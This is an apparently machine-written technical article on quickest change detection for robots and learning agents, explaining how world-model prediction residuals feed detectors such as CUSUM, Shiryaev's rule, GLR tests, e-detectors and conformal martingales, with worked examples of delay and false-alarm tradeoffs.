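# Detecting changes in an agent's environment quickly enough to keep it safe

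## How an agent's model of the world can go out of date

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that uses a stream of observations to detect when the process producing them has changed. A good method raises an alarm soon after a change and rarely raises a false one. The field grew out of industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026). A newer use is in learning agents, many of which have a model of how their environment responds to their actions. The model is accurate only while the environment responds as it did during training.

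A four-legged walking robot's model of the world can go out of date when its motors suddenly lose half their strength, a fault that Yang (2026) imposes on a simulated walker in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*. The robot's software is unchanged and sends the same commands, but the legs push half as hard, so predictions that were good a moment ago are now wrong. The question is whether these prediction errors can reveal the fault before the robot falls over.

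### States, actions and the transition kernel

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a 68 kg quadruped that is fairly representative of what such robots measure and do. Fifty times a second, the controller reads the joint angles, the body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity and the foot positions, then outputs a target angle for every joint. A feedback rule turns each target into a torque, the twisting force that the motor applies. The rule increases the torque as the joint gets further from its target and subtracts a damping term that grows with the joint's speed.

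Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, describes this situation as a Markov decision process. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sets out the standard version. Its parts are:

- the state s, here the robot's posture and motion at one instant;
- the action a, here the set of joint targets;
- the transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the present state and the action, also called the dynamics;
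- the reward r, a number for each step, here higher when the robot walks at the requested speed and lower when it falls or wastes energy;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent is trained to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

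Real robots do not measure their whole state. The quadruped's controller receives no readings of joint speeds, applied torques, foot contact or motor health. Engineers usually compensate by giving the controller a short history of recent observations and actions, from which it can infer some of the missing information. The weakening of the motor therefore has to be inferred.

### The world model

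A world model is the agent's learned approximation of the transition kernel. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) uses a neural network for this. In tests on ANYmal D, a quadruped controlled fifty times a second, the network takes in the last 32 observations and actions, which cover a little over half a second of walking. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each quantity in the next observation. The mean is its best guess, and the standard deviation estimates how far off that guess is likely to be. To predict further ahead, the network treats its own prediction as a real observation, adds the next action, and predicts again. Researchers call the resulting sequence of predictions a rollout.

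Training repeats three steps. The robot, or a simulation of it, collects data with its current policy. The network adjusts its parameters to fit that data. The policy then improves by training on the network's predictions, where a fall can't damage the robot. Li and colleagues trained policies this way over rollouts of more than a hundred steps, and the policies worked on a real ANYmal D and on a humanoid robot.

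An agent can also use its world model to plan, in the strict sense, while it acts. It runs several candidate sequences of actions through the model, compares the predicted rewards, carries out the start of the best sequence, and plans again from its new state. An out-of-date model harms this process directly, because the agent ranks its options using wrong predictions. A policy trained inside the model is affected less directly, but it too was trained for a body that the robot no longer has.

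### Why the residual grows

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give a compact account of what a weak motor does. Each joint has a health h between 0 and 1, and the action that the joint carries out is h times the action that the policy commanded. For the robot with halved motors, h = ½ everywhere, and the new transition kernel is

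P_new(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, ½a).

The laws of motion are the same, but a given command now has a different effect. Since the world model takes commands as input, it now models the wrong kernel. A change in the kernel itself is a dynamics shift. On a robot with joint targets, such as the quadruped above, the fault means the joints receive half the torque that the feedback rule computes, so the legs sag a little and lag behind their targets.

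The residual is the difference between what the world model predicted and what the sensors then measured, usually divided by the standard deviation that the model expects:

residual = (observed − predicted) / standard deviation.

While the model is right, residuals scatter around zero with a typical size of about 1. If the policy commands a hard push at the knee, the model might predict that the joint will speed up by 0.8 radians per second over the next fiftieth of a second, give or take 0.2. If the motor delivers only half the torque, the joint speeds up by 0.4, ignoring gravity and friction, and the residual is (0.4 − 0.8) / 0.2 = −2. If the command is a quarter as strong, the model predicts 0.2, the joint speeds up by 0.1, and the residual is −0.5, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. The same fault is therefore much harder to detect when the robot is standing around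 than when it is pushing hard.

The error grows as the model predicts further ahead. If the strong command continues for eight steps and the model feeds its own output back in, the predicted joint speed is wrong by 0.4 after one step and by 3.2 after eight. Domberg and Schildbach (2026) make use of this in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* by comparing predictions up to 15 steps ahead with what later happened, then averaging the absolute errors over the steps and all the measured variables. However, longer predictions take longer to check, because each can be scored only once the moment it refers to has arrived.

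Large residuals matter because the policy learned from the same data as the model. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) warn that the trained policy is no longer reliable after such a change in the environment, and that the agent may endanger itself or the people around it. They say the agent can either halt until an operator retrains it or try to adapt while running. Halting is the simplest fallback, which is a trusted behaviour the agent switches to after an alarm. Both responses can begin only after the change has been detected.

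### Abrupt changes, drift and single odd observations

The change-point is the unknown time at which the dynamics change. When a power stage fails, the change-point is a single instant. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives quick equipment failure as an example of what data-stream researchers call sudden drift. Other changes take time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives each change a start, an end and a width, which is the time between them. An abrupt change has width zero. Wider changes include gradual and incremental drift. In gradual drift, old and new behaviour alternate for a while, with the new becoming more common, as when a loose connector cuts out more and more often. In incremental drift, the old behaviour changes continuously into the new.

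Heat can make a robot's motors drift in this way. As a motor heats up, its magnetic flux weakens and the resistance of its windings rises, so less torque is available, as *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) explains for a robot running at its limits. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) recorded motor temperatures on Unitree Go2 quadrupeds. They found that an extra 10 watts of heat in a motor warms it by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by some twenty degrees. One learned controller, with 5 kg on the robot's back, walked for 19 minutes before overheating shut the robot down, which happens at around 86 °C. In a run like that, the motors warm slowly but the shutdown is sudden. The study recorded temperatures, not prediction errors, so it doesn't show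 how early a rise in prediction error would have given warning.

Drift can be hard to detect. If the motors lost half their strength evenly over half an hour, the loss would spread over 90,000 control steps. The residual for a hard push would still fall gradually from 0 to −2 if it were measured against a fixed world model, but it would hardly change if measured against a model that keeps learning, or against the average residual of the last few seconds. Drift also has no single moment from which to count the detection delay.

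A single odd observation may come from a brief disturbance rather than a lasting change. When the robot steps on a loose stone and one foot slips, the residual is as large for a step or two as after a real fault. Zollicoffer and colleagues exclude such one-off errors from their definition of novelty, which requires a permanent change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ε-WM*, make the same distinction and point out that an impact and a lasting change may look alike at first. Their world model therefore keeps two running corrections. The fast one shrinks by a fifth at every step, so half of it is gone after about three steps, while the slow one accumulates errors and does not decay. A bump should mostly affect the fast correction, and a new payload should affect both. Any method that distinguishes a brief disturbance from a lasting change needs several observations, which limits how quickly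 it can respond safely.

The model's prediction errors can also stay large under covariate shift, when the robot's dynamics are unchanged but it enters states that its training data hardly covered. Persistent errors alone therefore do not show that the dynamics have changed.

### Delay and false alarms

The simplest detector raises an alarm the first time the size of a residual exceeds a fixed threshold. Here is an invented series for the walking robot, with the change-point at step 11.

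| Steps | Size of the residual at each step |
|---|---|
| 1–10, full strength | 0.4, 1.1, 0.2, 0.9, 2.3, 0.6, 0.3, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 |
| 11–20, half strength | 1.4, 1.9, 0.9, 2.6, 1.7, 2.2, 3.2, 1.1, 2.8, 1.8 |

The 2.3 at step 5 is a stone underfoot. What the detector makes of the series depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | First alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | step 5 | false alarm |
| 2.5 | step 14 | delay of 3 steps (0.06 seconds) |
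| 3.0 | step 17 | delay of 6 steps (0.12 seconds) |
| 3.5 | none | missed detection |

A false alarm is an alarm raised before the change-point. The detection delay is the time from the change-point to the alarm. A missed detection is a failure to raise an alarm before a deadline, which here is the end of the 20-step series. Most detectors will eventually fire if given long enough, so the deadline determines whether a late alarm counts as a miss or a long delay. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) takes this view and treats a false alarm and an overlong delay as two bad events whose probabilities the designer wants to control.

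Twenty steps are too few to judge a threshold by. The usual measure of false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, the average wait for an alarm when nothing ever changes. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 before the change and mean 2 after it, and the robot takes fifty readings a second, the averages are easy to calculate.

| Threshold | Mean time to false alarm | Average time to alarm after the change |
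|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 5 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| 5 | 10 hours | 15 seconds |

None of the options in these rows is attractive. A robot that stops for no reason every five minutes is of little use, and fifteen seconds is probably far too long a delay for one that is struggling to stay upright. Real residuals are also likely to be more erratic than they would be under a normal distribution, since every footfall jolts the sensors. Domberg and Schildbach use a similar rule, with the threshold three standard deviations from a rolling mean, but they first average over many steps and variables, which smooths out much of the noise.

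Much of the trouble comes from judging each residual alone. In the invented series, only two of the ten residuals before the change exceed 1.1, whereas eight of the ten after it do, so the run of values is decisive even though no single value is. Detectors such as CUSUM use such runs by adding up evidence over time. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a change too small to see by eye, in which the average of a noisy signal moves by a tenth of the signal's standard deviation at observation 500. With an alarm threshold of 2 on the accumulated evidence, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. Accumulating evidence improves the tradeoff between fast detection and false alarms but does not eliminate it. Lowering the threshold to 1 would bring the alarm sooner after a change, but in this series it produces a false alarm at observation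 112.

### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can help show how well such alarms work. Theorems can establish the shortest possible detection delay for a given rate of false alarms, if their assumptions about the data hold. Simulations can show how a detector behaves over thousands of repeated faults that begin at exactly known times, but only for faults that the programmers thought to include. Trials on physical robots can show whether the detector still works with real friction, heat and sensor noise, though usually in only a handful of runs. Recorded data can show how often a detector would have raised false alarms over long periods of normal operation, but not what would have happened if the machine had acted on those alarms.

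## Delay and false alarms when both sets of dynamics are known

Quickest-detection theory gives its strongest results when the designer knows the distribution of the residuals both before and after the change, and the only unknown is when the change happens. This might be roughly true of a fault that engineers have seen many times, such as a motor that loses half its torque. For most faults the designer knows less, so the delays calculated this way are closer to a best case than to a forecast.

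### Adding up the evidence

Let f₀ be the probability density of a residual x before the change, and f₁ its density afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio of a single reading is

L = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ).

A positive L favours the new distribution and a negative L favours the old one. If the residuals are normal with unit variance and the change moves their mean from 0 to μ, then L = μx − μ²/2. In the walking robot whose motors lose half their strength, a hard push moves the mean residual by two standard deviations. If we count residuals in the direction of the fault as positive, then μ = 2 and L = 2x − 2, so a residual above 1 is evidence for the fault and one below 1 is evidence against it.

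The likelihoods of independent readings multiply, so their logarithms add. After n readings, the evidence that the change came at step k, compared with no change at all, is Lₖ + … + Lₙ. Since k is unknown, CUSUM uses whichever k makes this sum largest, or zero if every sum is negative. There is no need to repeat the search at every step. A new reading adds the same L to every sum already running, so their ranking stays the same, and a sum that has gone negative is worse than a fresh start. The search therefore reduces to

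Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Lₙ), with W₀ = 0,

and the alarm comes when W first reaches a threshold b. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the rule in 1954. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, Page was after a scheme that was easy to use and worked well, and the proofs that it was optimal came later.

With signs added to the residuals, the invented series for the robot gives these sums:

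| | Steps 1–10, full strength | Steps 11–20, half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.4, −1.1, 0.2, −0.9, 2.3, −0.6, 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.5 | 1.4, 1.9, 0.9, 2.6, 1.7, 2.2, 3.2, 1.1, 2.8, 1.8 |
| W | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2.6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 2.6, 2.4, 5.6, 7.0, 9.4, 13.8, 14.0, 17.6, 19.2 |

The stone at step 5 takes the sum to 2.6, and the next ordinary reading cancels it. After the fault, the sum falls only once. A threshold of 5 gives an alarm at step 14, and a threshold of 10 gives one at step 17.

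The sum behaves this way because the average of L changes sign at the change-point. After the change, the average is the KL divergence of f₁ from f₀, written D(f₁‖f₀), which is positive whenever the two distributions differ. Before the change, it is −D(f₀‖f₁), which is negative. This is because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and under f₀ the average of f₁/f₀ is 1, whose logarithm is 0. For the normal shift, both divergences equal μ²/2.

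Without the reset to zero, an hour of normal walking at fifty readings a second and μ = 2 would lower the sum to about −360,000. If a fault then began, the robot would have to walk with it for another hour just to bring the sum back to zero.

CUSUM can also detect changes that do not affect the mean. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, simulated a signal whose standard deviation doubles at reading 200 while its mean stays the same. The average of L is −0.32 before the change and 0.81 after it. At 0.81 per reading, the sum should take about 12 readings to reach their threshold of 10, and in their run the alarm came at reading 212.

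### The delay formula

How long the sum takes to reach the threshold, with and without a change, gives the tradeoff between delay and false alarms.

Before the change, CUSUM runs in cycles, each starting at zero and ending in either a reset or a false alarm. Within a cycle, e^(sum of L) is a product of likelihood ratios, and its average stays at 1 however many readings go into it. Such a non-negative quantity reaches e^b with probability at most e^−b, so a false alarm takes at least e^b cycles on average. Each cycle uses at least one reading, so the mean time to false alarm is at least e^b readings. A threshold of b = log M is therefore high enough to guarantee a mean time of at least M.

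After the change, the sum gains D = D(f₁‖f₀) per reading on average. Wald's identity, a standard result about random sums, makes the average total at the alarm equal to D times the average number of readings. The total at the alarm is b plus a small overshoot, so the average number of readings is about b/D. Putting the two parts together gives the central approximation of the field:

delay ≈ log(mean time to false alarm) / KL divergence.

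CUSUM detects changes much faster than a threshold on single readings because its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Suppose residuals arrive fifty times a second and shift by two standard deviations. A single-reading threshold of 5 standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 10 hours and an average delay of 15 seconds. Ten hours is 1.8 million readings, and the logarithm of that is 14.4. Dividing by D, which is 2 here, gives a CUSUM delay of about 7 readings, or 0.14 seconds, roughly a hundred times faster for the same false alarm rate.

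### Ten readings a second, one false alarm a day

A standard example uses unit-variance residuals, ten readings a second, and a tolerance of one false alarm a day. A day contains 864,000 readings, and log 864,000 ≈ 13.7. The formula gives these delays:

| Shift in the mean residual (standard deviations) | KL divergence | Delay at one false alarm a day | Delay at one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
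| 2 | 2 | 7 readings (0.7 s) | 10 readings (1.0 s) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27 readings (2.7 s) | 39 readings (3.9 s) |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 109 readings (11 s) | 157 readings (16 s) |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | about 680 readings (68 s) | about 980 readings (98 s) |

Making false alarms 365 times rarer raises the threshold by log 365 ≈ 5.9. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes only about 12 more readings, or a little over a second. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about half a minute longer.

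The size of the shift affects the delay much more than the tolerance for false alarms does, because the KL divergence depends on the square of the shift. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay. Making the world model's predictions twice as precise doubles the shift in standardised residuals, which shortens the delay far more than accepting extra false alarms would.

### Which delay should be smallest?

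The average delay depends on when the change comes. If the sum is at 2.6 when the motor fails, the detector tends to sound sooner than if the sum were at zero. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Change, dependence, and discovery* that no single rule is fastest for every change-point. A detector that ignores the data and always sounds at reading 864,000 meets the requirement of one false alarm a day, and no detector has a shorter delay for a fault at that exact reading.

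Statisticians therefore usually compare the worst-case delays of detectors whose mean time to false alarm is at least M. Two definitions of the worst case are common. In both, T is the time of the alarm, k is the change-point and Eₖ is the average when the change comes at k.

- Lorden's delay is the largest value of Eₖ[(T − k + 1)⁺ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁] over every change-point k and every possible history of readings before it. The ⁺ means that negative values count as zero.
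- Pollak's delay is the largest value of Eₖ[T − k | T ≥ k] over every k. It averages over the histories in which no false alarm has occurred.

Lorden's definition is pessimistic, since it assumes that the fault comes just after the least helpful readings possible. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) shows that this definition follows from allowing the change time to depend on the observed history, whereas Pollak's follows from assuming that the change time is independent of the data. Lorden's assumption is often more realistic for robots. For example, a gearbox that strips during a hard landing fails at a moment closely tied to what the sensors have just recorded.

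For CUSUM the two definitions give the same delay, except that Lorden's counts one extra reading. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the expected delay is longest when the change happens while W is zero, because W can't be any lower, and the history before the change then makes no difference. A simulation can therefore estimate CUSUM's worst-case delay by starting with W at zero and the fault already present.

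*Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) gave the first optimality theorem for worst-case delay. As false alarms become rarer and M grows, the ratio of the smallest achievable worst-case delay to log M / D approaches 1, and CUSUM achieves this limit. When false alarms are very rare, the formula is therefore an approximate lower bound on the worst-case delay of any detector that uses only these readings.

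*Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) extended the result from large M to every M. If the threshold makes the mean time to false alarm exactly M, no other detector has a smaller delay by Lorden's measure.

*Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) proposed a criterion under which CUSUM does not have this exact optimality. The main alternative is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change-points, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. Its recursion is Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)e^(Lₙ), with R₀ = 0. Pollak altered the rule by drawing its starting value at random from a particular distribution, and proved that the delay then exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks to zero as false alarms become rarer.

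The choice between these rules matters little, because their delays all have the same leading term, log M / D. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites an earlier analysis of a change in drift, in which CUSUM was faster at detecting changes at the very start and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster at detecting changes long after the start. A robot that walks for hours before a fault is closer to the second case, but it would gain little by switching from CUSUM to Shiryaev–Roberts.

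### From independent readings to transition kernels

A robot's successive states are far from independent, because its current posture largely determines its next one. Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to such data in 1998. In Lai's version, which Tartakovsky and colleagues set out, f₀ and f₁ become densities for the next observation given everything observed so far. The theorem requires that the average of L after the change reliably settle at some positive number I, whatever came before. For large M, the smallest possible worst-case delay is then about (log M)/I, and CUSUM again attains it. Moustakides' exact result does not carry over to this general setting.

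For an agent, the density of the next state given the past is simply the transition kernel. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, write the increment for a change from kernel P₀ to kernel P₁ as

Lₜ = log( P₁(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / P₀(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ),

and the delay as

delay ≈ log(mean time to false alarm) / I,

where I is the long-run average of Lₜ after the change. Its value depends on the agent's policy, because the actions determine which transitions the agent gets to observe.

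L can be calculated from the ordinary residual of the old world model, x, if both kernels predict normal distributions with the same spread. If their means differ by δ standard deviations in a given state and action, then L = δx − δ²/2, and I is the average of δ²/2 over the steps the agent takes. For the halved motor, a hard push has δ = 2, so δ²/2 is 2, while a push a quarter as strong has δ = 0.5, so δ²/2 is only 0.125. With one false alarm a day at ten readings a second, detecting the fault would take 7 readings if the robot only pushed hard and 109 if it only pushed gently.

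Using residuals also reduces the trouble caused by dependence between states. Each residual is the difference between what happens and what the world model predicts from the current state and action. If the model is exactly right, the residuals before the change contain only fresh noise, so once standardised they are independent even though the states are not.

### Shiryaev's rule

Lorden and Pollak treat the change-point as an unknown constant. In 1963 Albert Shiryaev instead gave it a probability distribution. In this model, a change that has not yet happened happens at the next reading with a fixed probability ρ. The detector keeps track of p, the probability that the change has already occurred, and updates it in two steps. It first allows for a change since the last reading:

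q = p + (1 − p)ρ.

It then applies Bayes' rule to the new reading:

new p = q·e^L / (q·e^L + 1 − q).

Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, summarise the optimal policy as stopping as soon as this probability exceeds a fixed level. Among all rules whose probability of a false alarm is at most α, this policy has the smallest average delay. The probability is also easier to interpret than W, since an operator can weigh a 90% probability of a fault against the consequences of stopping.

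For very small α, Veeravalli and Banerjee give the delay as

delay ≈ |log α| / (D + |log(1 − ρ)|).

The second term in the denominator comes from the prior. If a change occurs about once every 100 readings, this term is 0.01. That adds only 2% to the D of 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation, but 50% to the D of 0.02 for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. Knowing how often changes occur is therefore useful when they are frequent and hard to detect. CUSUM does not use this knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (Cooper and Meyn, 2025) cites earlier work showing that CUSUM's average delay in Shiryaev's setting can exceed the optimum by a factor that depends on the prior.

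Robot faults are usually rare, and the small-α formula then underestimates the delay. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 hours, or 36 million readings at ten a second. The prior adds almost nothing to the denominator, but overcoming prior odds of 36 million to one takes log 36,000,000 ≈ 17.4 units of evidence. Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1% takes another 4.6. At a shift of one standard deviation, the delay is about 44 readings, where the formula gives 9. The 1% limit is also strict, since it amounts to about one false alarm in 100,000 hours. If the designer's guess at ρ is wrong, these figures are wrong too, which is a good reason to prefer CUSUM when there are no fault records for estimating ρ.

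### Where the formula goes wrong

The theorems describe the limit as false alarms become extremely rare, and their leading terms can be far off at low thresholds. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule for a shift of one standard deviation with ρ = 0.01. When the probability of a false alarm was 12%, the average delay was 6.9 readings, while the formula above gives 4.1. When the probability was about six in a million, the average delay was 27.6 readings, while the formula gives 23.7. A refined formula that allows for the overshoot gives 10.3 and 30.2 readings, which are too high, probably partly because it assumes that the change comes at the first reading.

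For CUSUM the simple formula tends to overstate the delay, because e^b is only a lower bound on the mean time to false alarm. A closer approximation treats the sum as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, with a steady drift. For the normal shift it gives

mean time to false alarm ≈ (e^b − b − 1) / D

delay ≈ (b − 1 + e^−b) / D,

with 1.17μ added to b in both to allow for the gaps between readings. By this reckoning, a threshold of 13.7 gives a false alarm about every six days at a shift of one standard deviation, and about every two months at a shift of 0.2. If the designer lowers the threshold until false alarms really do come once a day, the delays fall to about 24 and 440 readings. The 27 in the standard example is thus nearly right, but the 680 is too high by about half.

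The discrepancy is larger still for the signal that Xie and colleagues used, whose mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. With their threshold of 2, the Brownian approximation gives about 1,000 readings between false alarms and an average delay of about 250 readings. For the same false-alarm rate, the simple formula gives a delay of almost 1,400. CUSUM needed 60 readings in their series, which was rather lucky given the average of about 250.

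The theorems also leave out this kind of luck, because they concern only averages. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection*, note that for a high threshold the delay is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the threshold divided by the drift, but the thresholds in use are not high enough to make the delay that predictable. In the standard example, with an average delay of 27 readings, the standard deviation is about 10 readings, and roughly one change in twenty takes more than 45 readings to detect. At a shift of 0.2, the slowest one in twenty take nearly two minutes or more. If a robot will fall unless the alarm comes within a fixed time, the average delay is a poor guide to its safety, and *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) cautions that the classical criteria may not suit such cases.

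The time until a false alarm varies even more. It has roughly an exponential distribution, so a detector that averages one false alarm a day has about a 4% chance of raising one in its first hour and about a 37% chance of raising none in a whole day.

The theorems also require L to be the true log-likelihood ratio. Cooper and Meyn's 2024 analysis covers other increments, provided that their average is negative before the change and positive after it. CUSUM still works under that condition, but the threshold relates differently to the false alarm rate. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 13.7 is designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation, but the world model is slightly wrong from the start, so residuals average 0.2 instead of 0. The sum's downward drift weakens from 0.5 to 0.3 per reading, and by the Brownian approximation the mean time to false alarm drops from about six days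 to a little over an hour. If the residuals average more than 0.5, the sum climbs steadily towards the threshold even though nothing has changed.

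## Guarantees when the new dynamics are unknown

CUSUM needs two densities for every reading, the old density f₀ and the new density f₁, and a deployed robot has neither exactly. Its world model approximates f₀, but it usually has no estimate of f₁, because a motor can weaken by any amount and many other parts can fail. Several kinds of detector replace the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ with something the robot can calculate. The important question is how much of CUSUM's guarantee they keep. With CUSUM, a threshold of log M makes the mean time to false alarm at least M readings.

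### Estimating the size of the change

Suppose the designer knows that a fault shifts the mean of normal, unit-variance residuals, but not by how much. A generalized likelihood-ratio (GLR) test uses the shift that best fits the data. If m residuals add up to S, the evidence for a shift of μ is μS − mμ²/2. This is largest when μ is the average residual, S/m, where it equals S²/(2m). The detector calculates this maximum for every possible start of the change and raises an alarm when the largest value reaches the threshold.

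In the invented series for the walking robot, the first four residuals after the fault add up to 6.8, so the GLR statistic is 6.8²/8 ≈ 5.8. CUSUM, which was given the true shift of 2, had reached 5.6 by then. The GLR statistic is higher because fitting the shift to the readings always favours the hypothesis of a change, even when nothing has changed. For a fixed μ, the likelihood ratio averages 1 before the change, and CUSUM's guarantee depends on this. The best-fitting ratio for a single reading is e^(x²/2), whose average before the change is infinite. A threshold of log M is therefore too low, and the designer must justify a higher one. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* does this for a shift between two unknown means. Its GLR test keeps the probability of a false alarm over a fixed horizon of T readings below a chosen level, and the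 detection delay grows only as log T, provided that enough normal readings come before the change.

The GLR test also takes a lot of computation. It can't keep a single running sum as CUSUM does, because every possible start has its own best-fitting shift. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that memory and computing time grow at least in proportion to the number of readings. Engineers usually consider only starts within a recent window, but the right window length depends on the size of the shift, which is unknown. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations adds about 0.02 to the evidence per reading. A window of 100 readings would collect about 2.5 on average, and reaching a threshold of 13.7 would take a window of nearly 700.

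*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) describes a method that needs less computation. It estimates the shift from a window of readings and uses the estimate in the ordinary CUSUM recursion. If the estimate uses only earlier readings, the original guarantee still holds, because the estimate is fixed before the next reading arrives and the likelihood ratio again averages 1.

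### Averaging over possible changes

Another way to keep the guarantee is to average the likelihood ratio over many possible shifts. If each ratio averages 1 before the change, so does any fixed mixture of them. With a standard normal distribution as the weights, the evidence from m readings is

S²/(2(m + 1)) − ½ log(m + 1).

The second term accounts for most of the extra delay caused by not knowing the shift, and it is small. At ten readings a second and one false alarm a day, detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 31 readings, compared with 27 when the shift is known. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 830 instead of 680. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a version by Lai that uses a window of w readings and works for dependent data. A threshold of log(2w/α) keeps the probability of a false alarm below α in every stretch of w readings, and to leading order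 the delay is as short as if the designer had known the new dynamics.

Shin and colleagues generalise the property that makes this work. They define an e-detector as a non-negative running quantity M that satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ for when to stop and every distribution that the readings might have before the change. If the detector raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, then M is at least 1/α at that moment, so the mean time to false alarm is at least 1/α.

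Gambling gives a simple way to build one. At each reading a new gambler arrives with one pound and starts betting that the dynamics have just changed. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by some non-negative factor B, whose average, given everything seen so far, is at most 1 if nothing has changed. After n readings the gamblers have brought n pounds between them, so on average they hold no more than n. Adding up all their money gives an e-detector of the Shiryaev–Roberts type:

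Mₙ = Bₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

Following only the richest gambler gives the CUSUM type:

Mₙ = Bₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1).

With the same threshold, an alarm based on the gamblers' total wealth never sounds later than one based on the richest gambler's wealth, as in CUSUM. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend using the total when the designer knows too little about the old distribution to calculate a tighter threshold for CUSUM.

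The factor B can be a likelihood ratio, but other choices don't require a full model of the readings. Shin and colleagues applied their method to the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the difference never exceeded 80 points and that its average before the change was −1 or lower. They set the detector's mean time to false alarm to at least 1,000 games, and it raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. One alarm on one series is little evidence about typical delays, but the example shows that the false-alarm guarantee holds under few assumptions, without requiring the games to be independent or follow the same distribution. The bounds on the delay require more, including that readings after the change are independent of those before it.

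The right bet depends on the unknown change, so an e-detector usually mixes several bets. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of bets it needs depends on the threshold and on the gap between the old and new families of distributions.

### Betting on ranks

Conformal test martingales need no formula for f₀ either. The first attempt to detect changes with them was in 2005, according to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017). In the version in *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021), the detector calculates a p-value for each new residual, which is the fraction of all residuals so far that are smaller, with ties broken at random. If the residuals are equally likely to arrive in any order, the newest one is equally likely to have any rank. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the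 distribution of the residuals.

The detector starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this uniformity. Each bet multiplies the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is 1 for a bet on large p-values, −1 for a bet on small ones and 0 for no bet. If p is uniform, the multiplier averages 1, so the capital is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its present value. Ville's inequality then gives

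P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the detector runs. But these cautious bets can multiply the capital by at most 1.5 per reading, so the detector needs at least 12 readings to raise an alarm.

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on predictions of wine quality. They trained models on white wines, showed the detector 1,000 more white wines, and then switched to red. With a random forest as the predictor, the median delay was 70 wines. The median rose to 222 when they used only the size of each residual, because the errors on red wines tended to have the same sign. A robot's detector should likewise keep the signs of its residuals if faults tend to shift them in one direction. In some runs the capital stopped growing because red wines had joined the comparison set and no longer looked unusual. Data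 from a fault soon after a robot starts work could likewise join the comparison set and make the fault look normal.

### Never alarming and alarming rarely

Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, while CUSUM's guarantee concerns the mean time to one. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) explains that no detector can have both a false-alarm probability below 1 and a finite mean time to false alarm. For example, a detector with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm has at least a 99% chance of never raising one, so its mean time to false alarm is infinite. Any detector with a finite mean time is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

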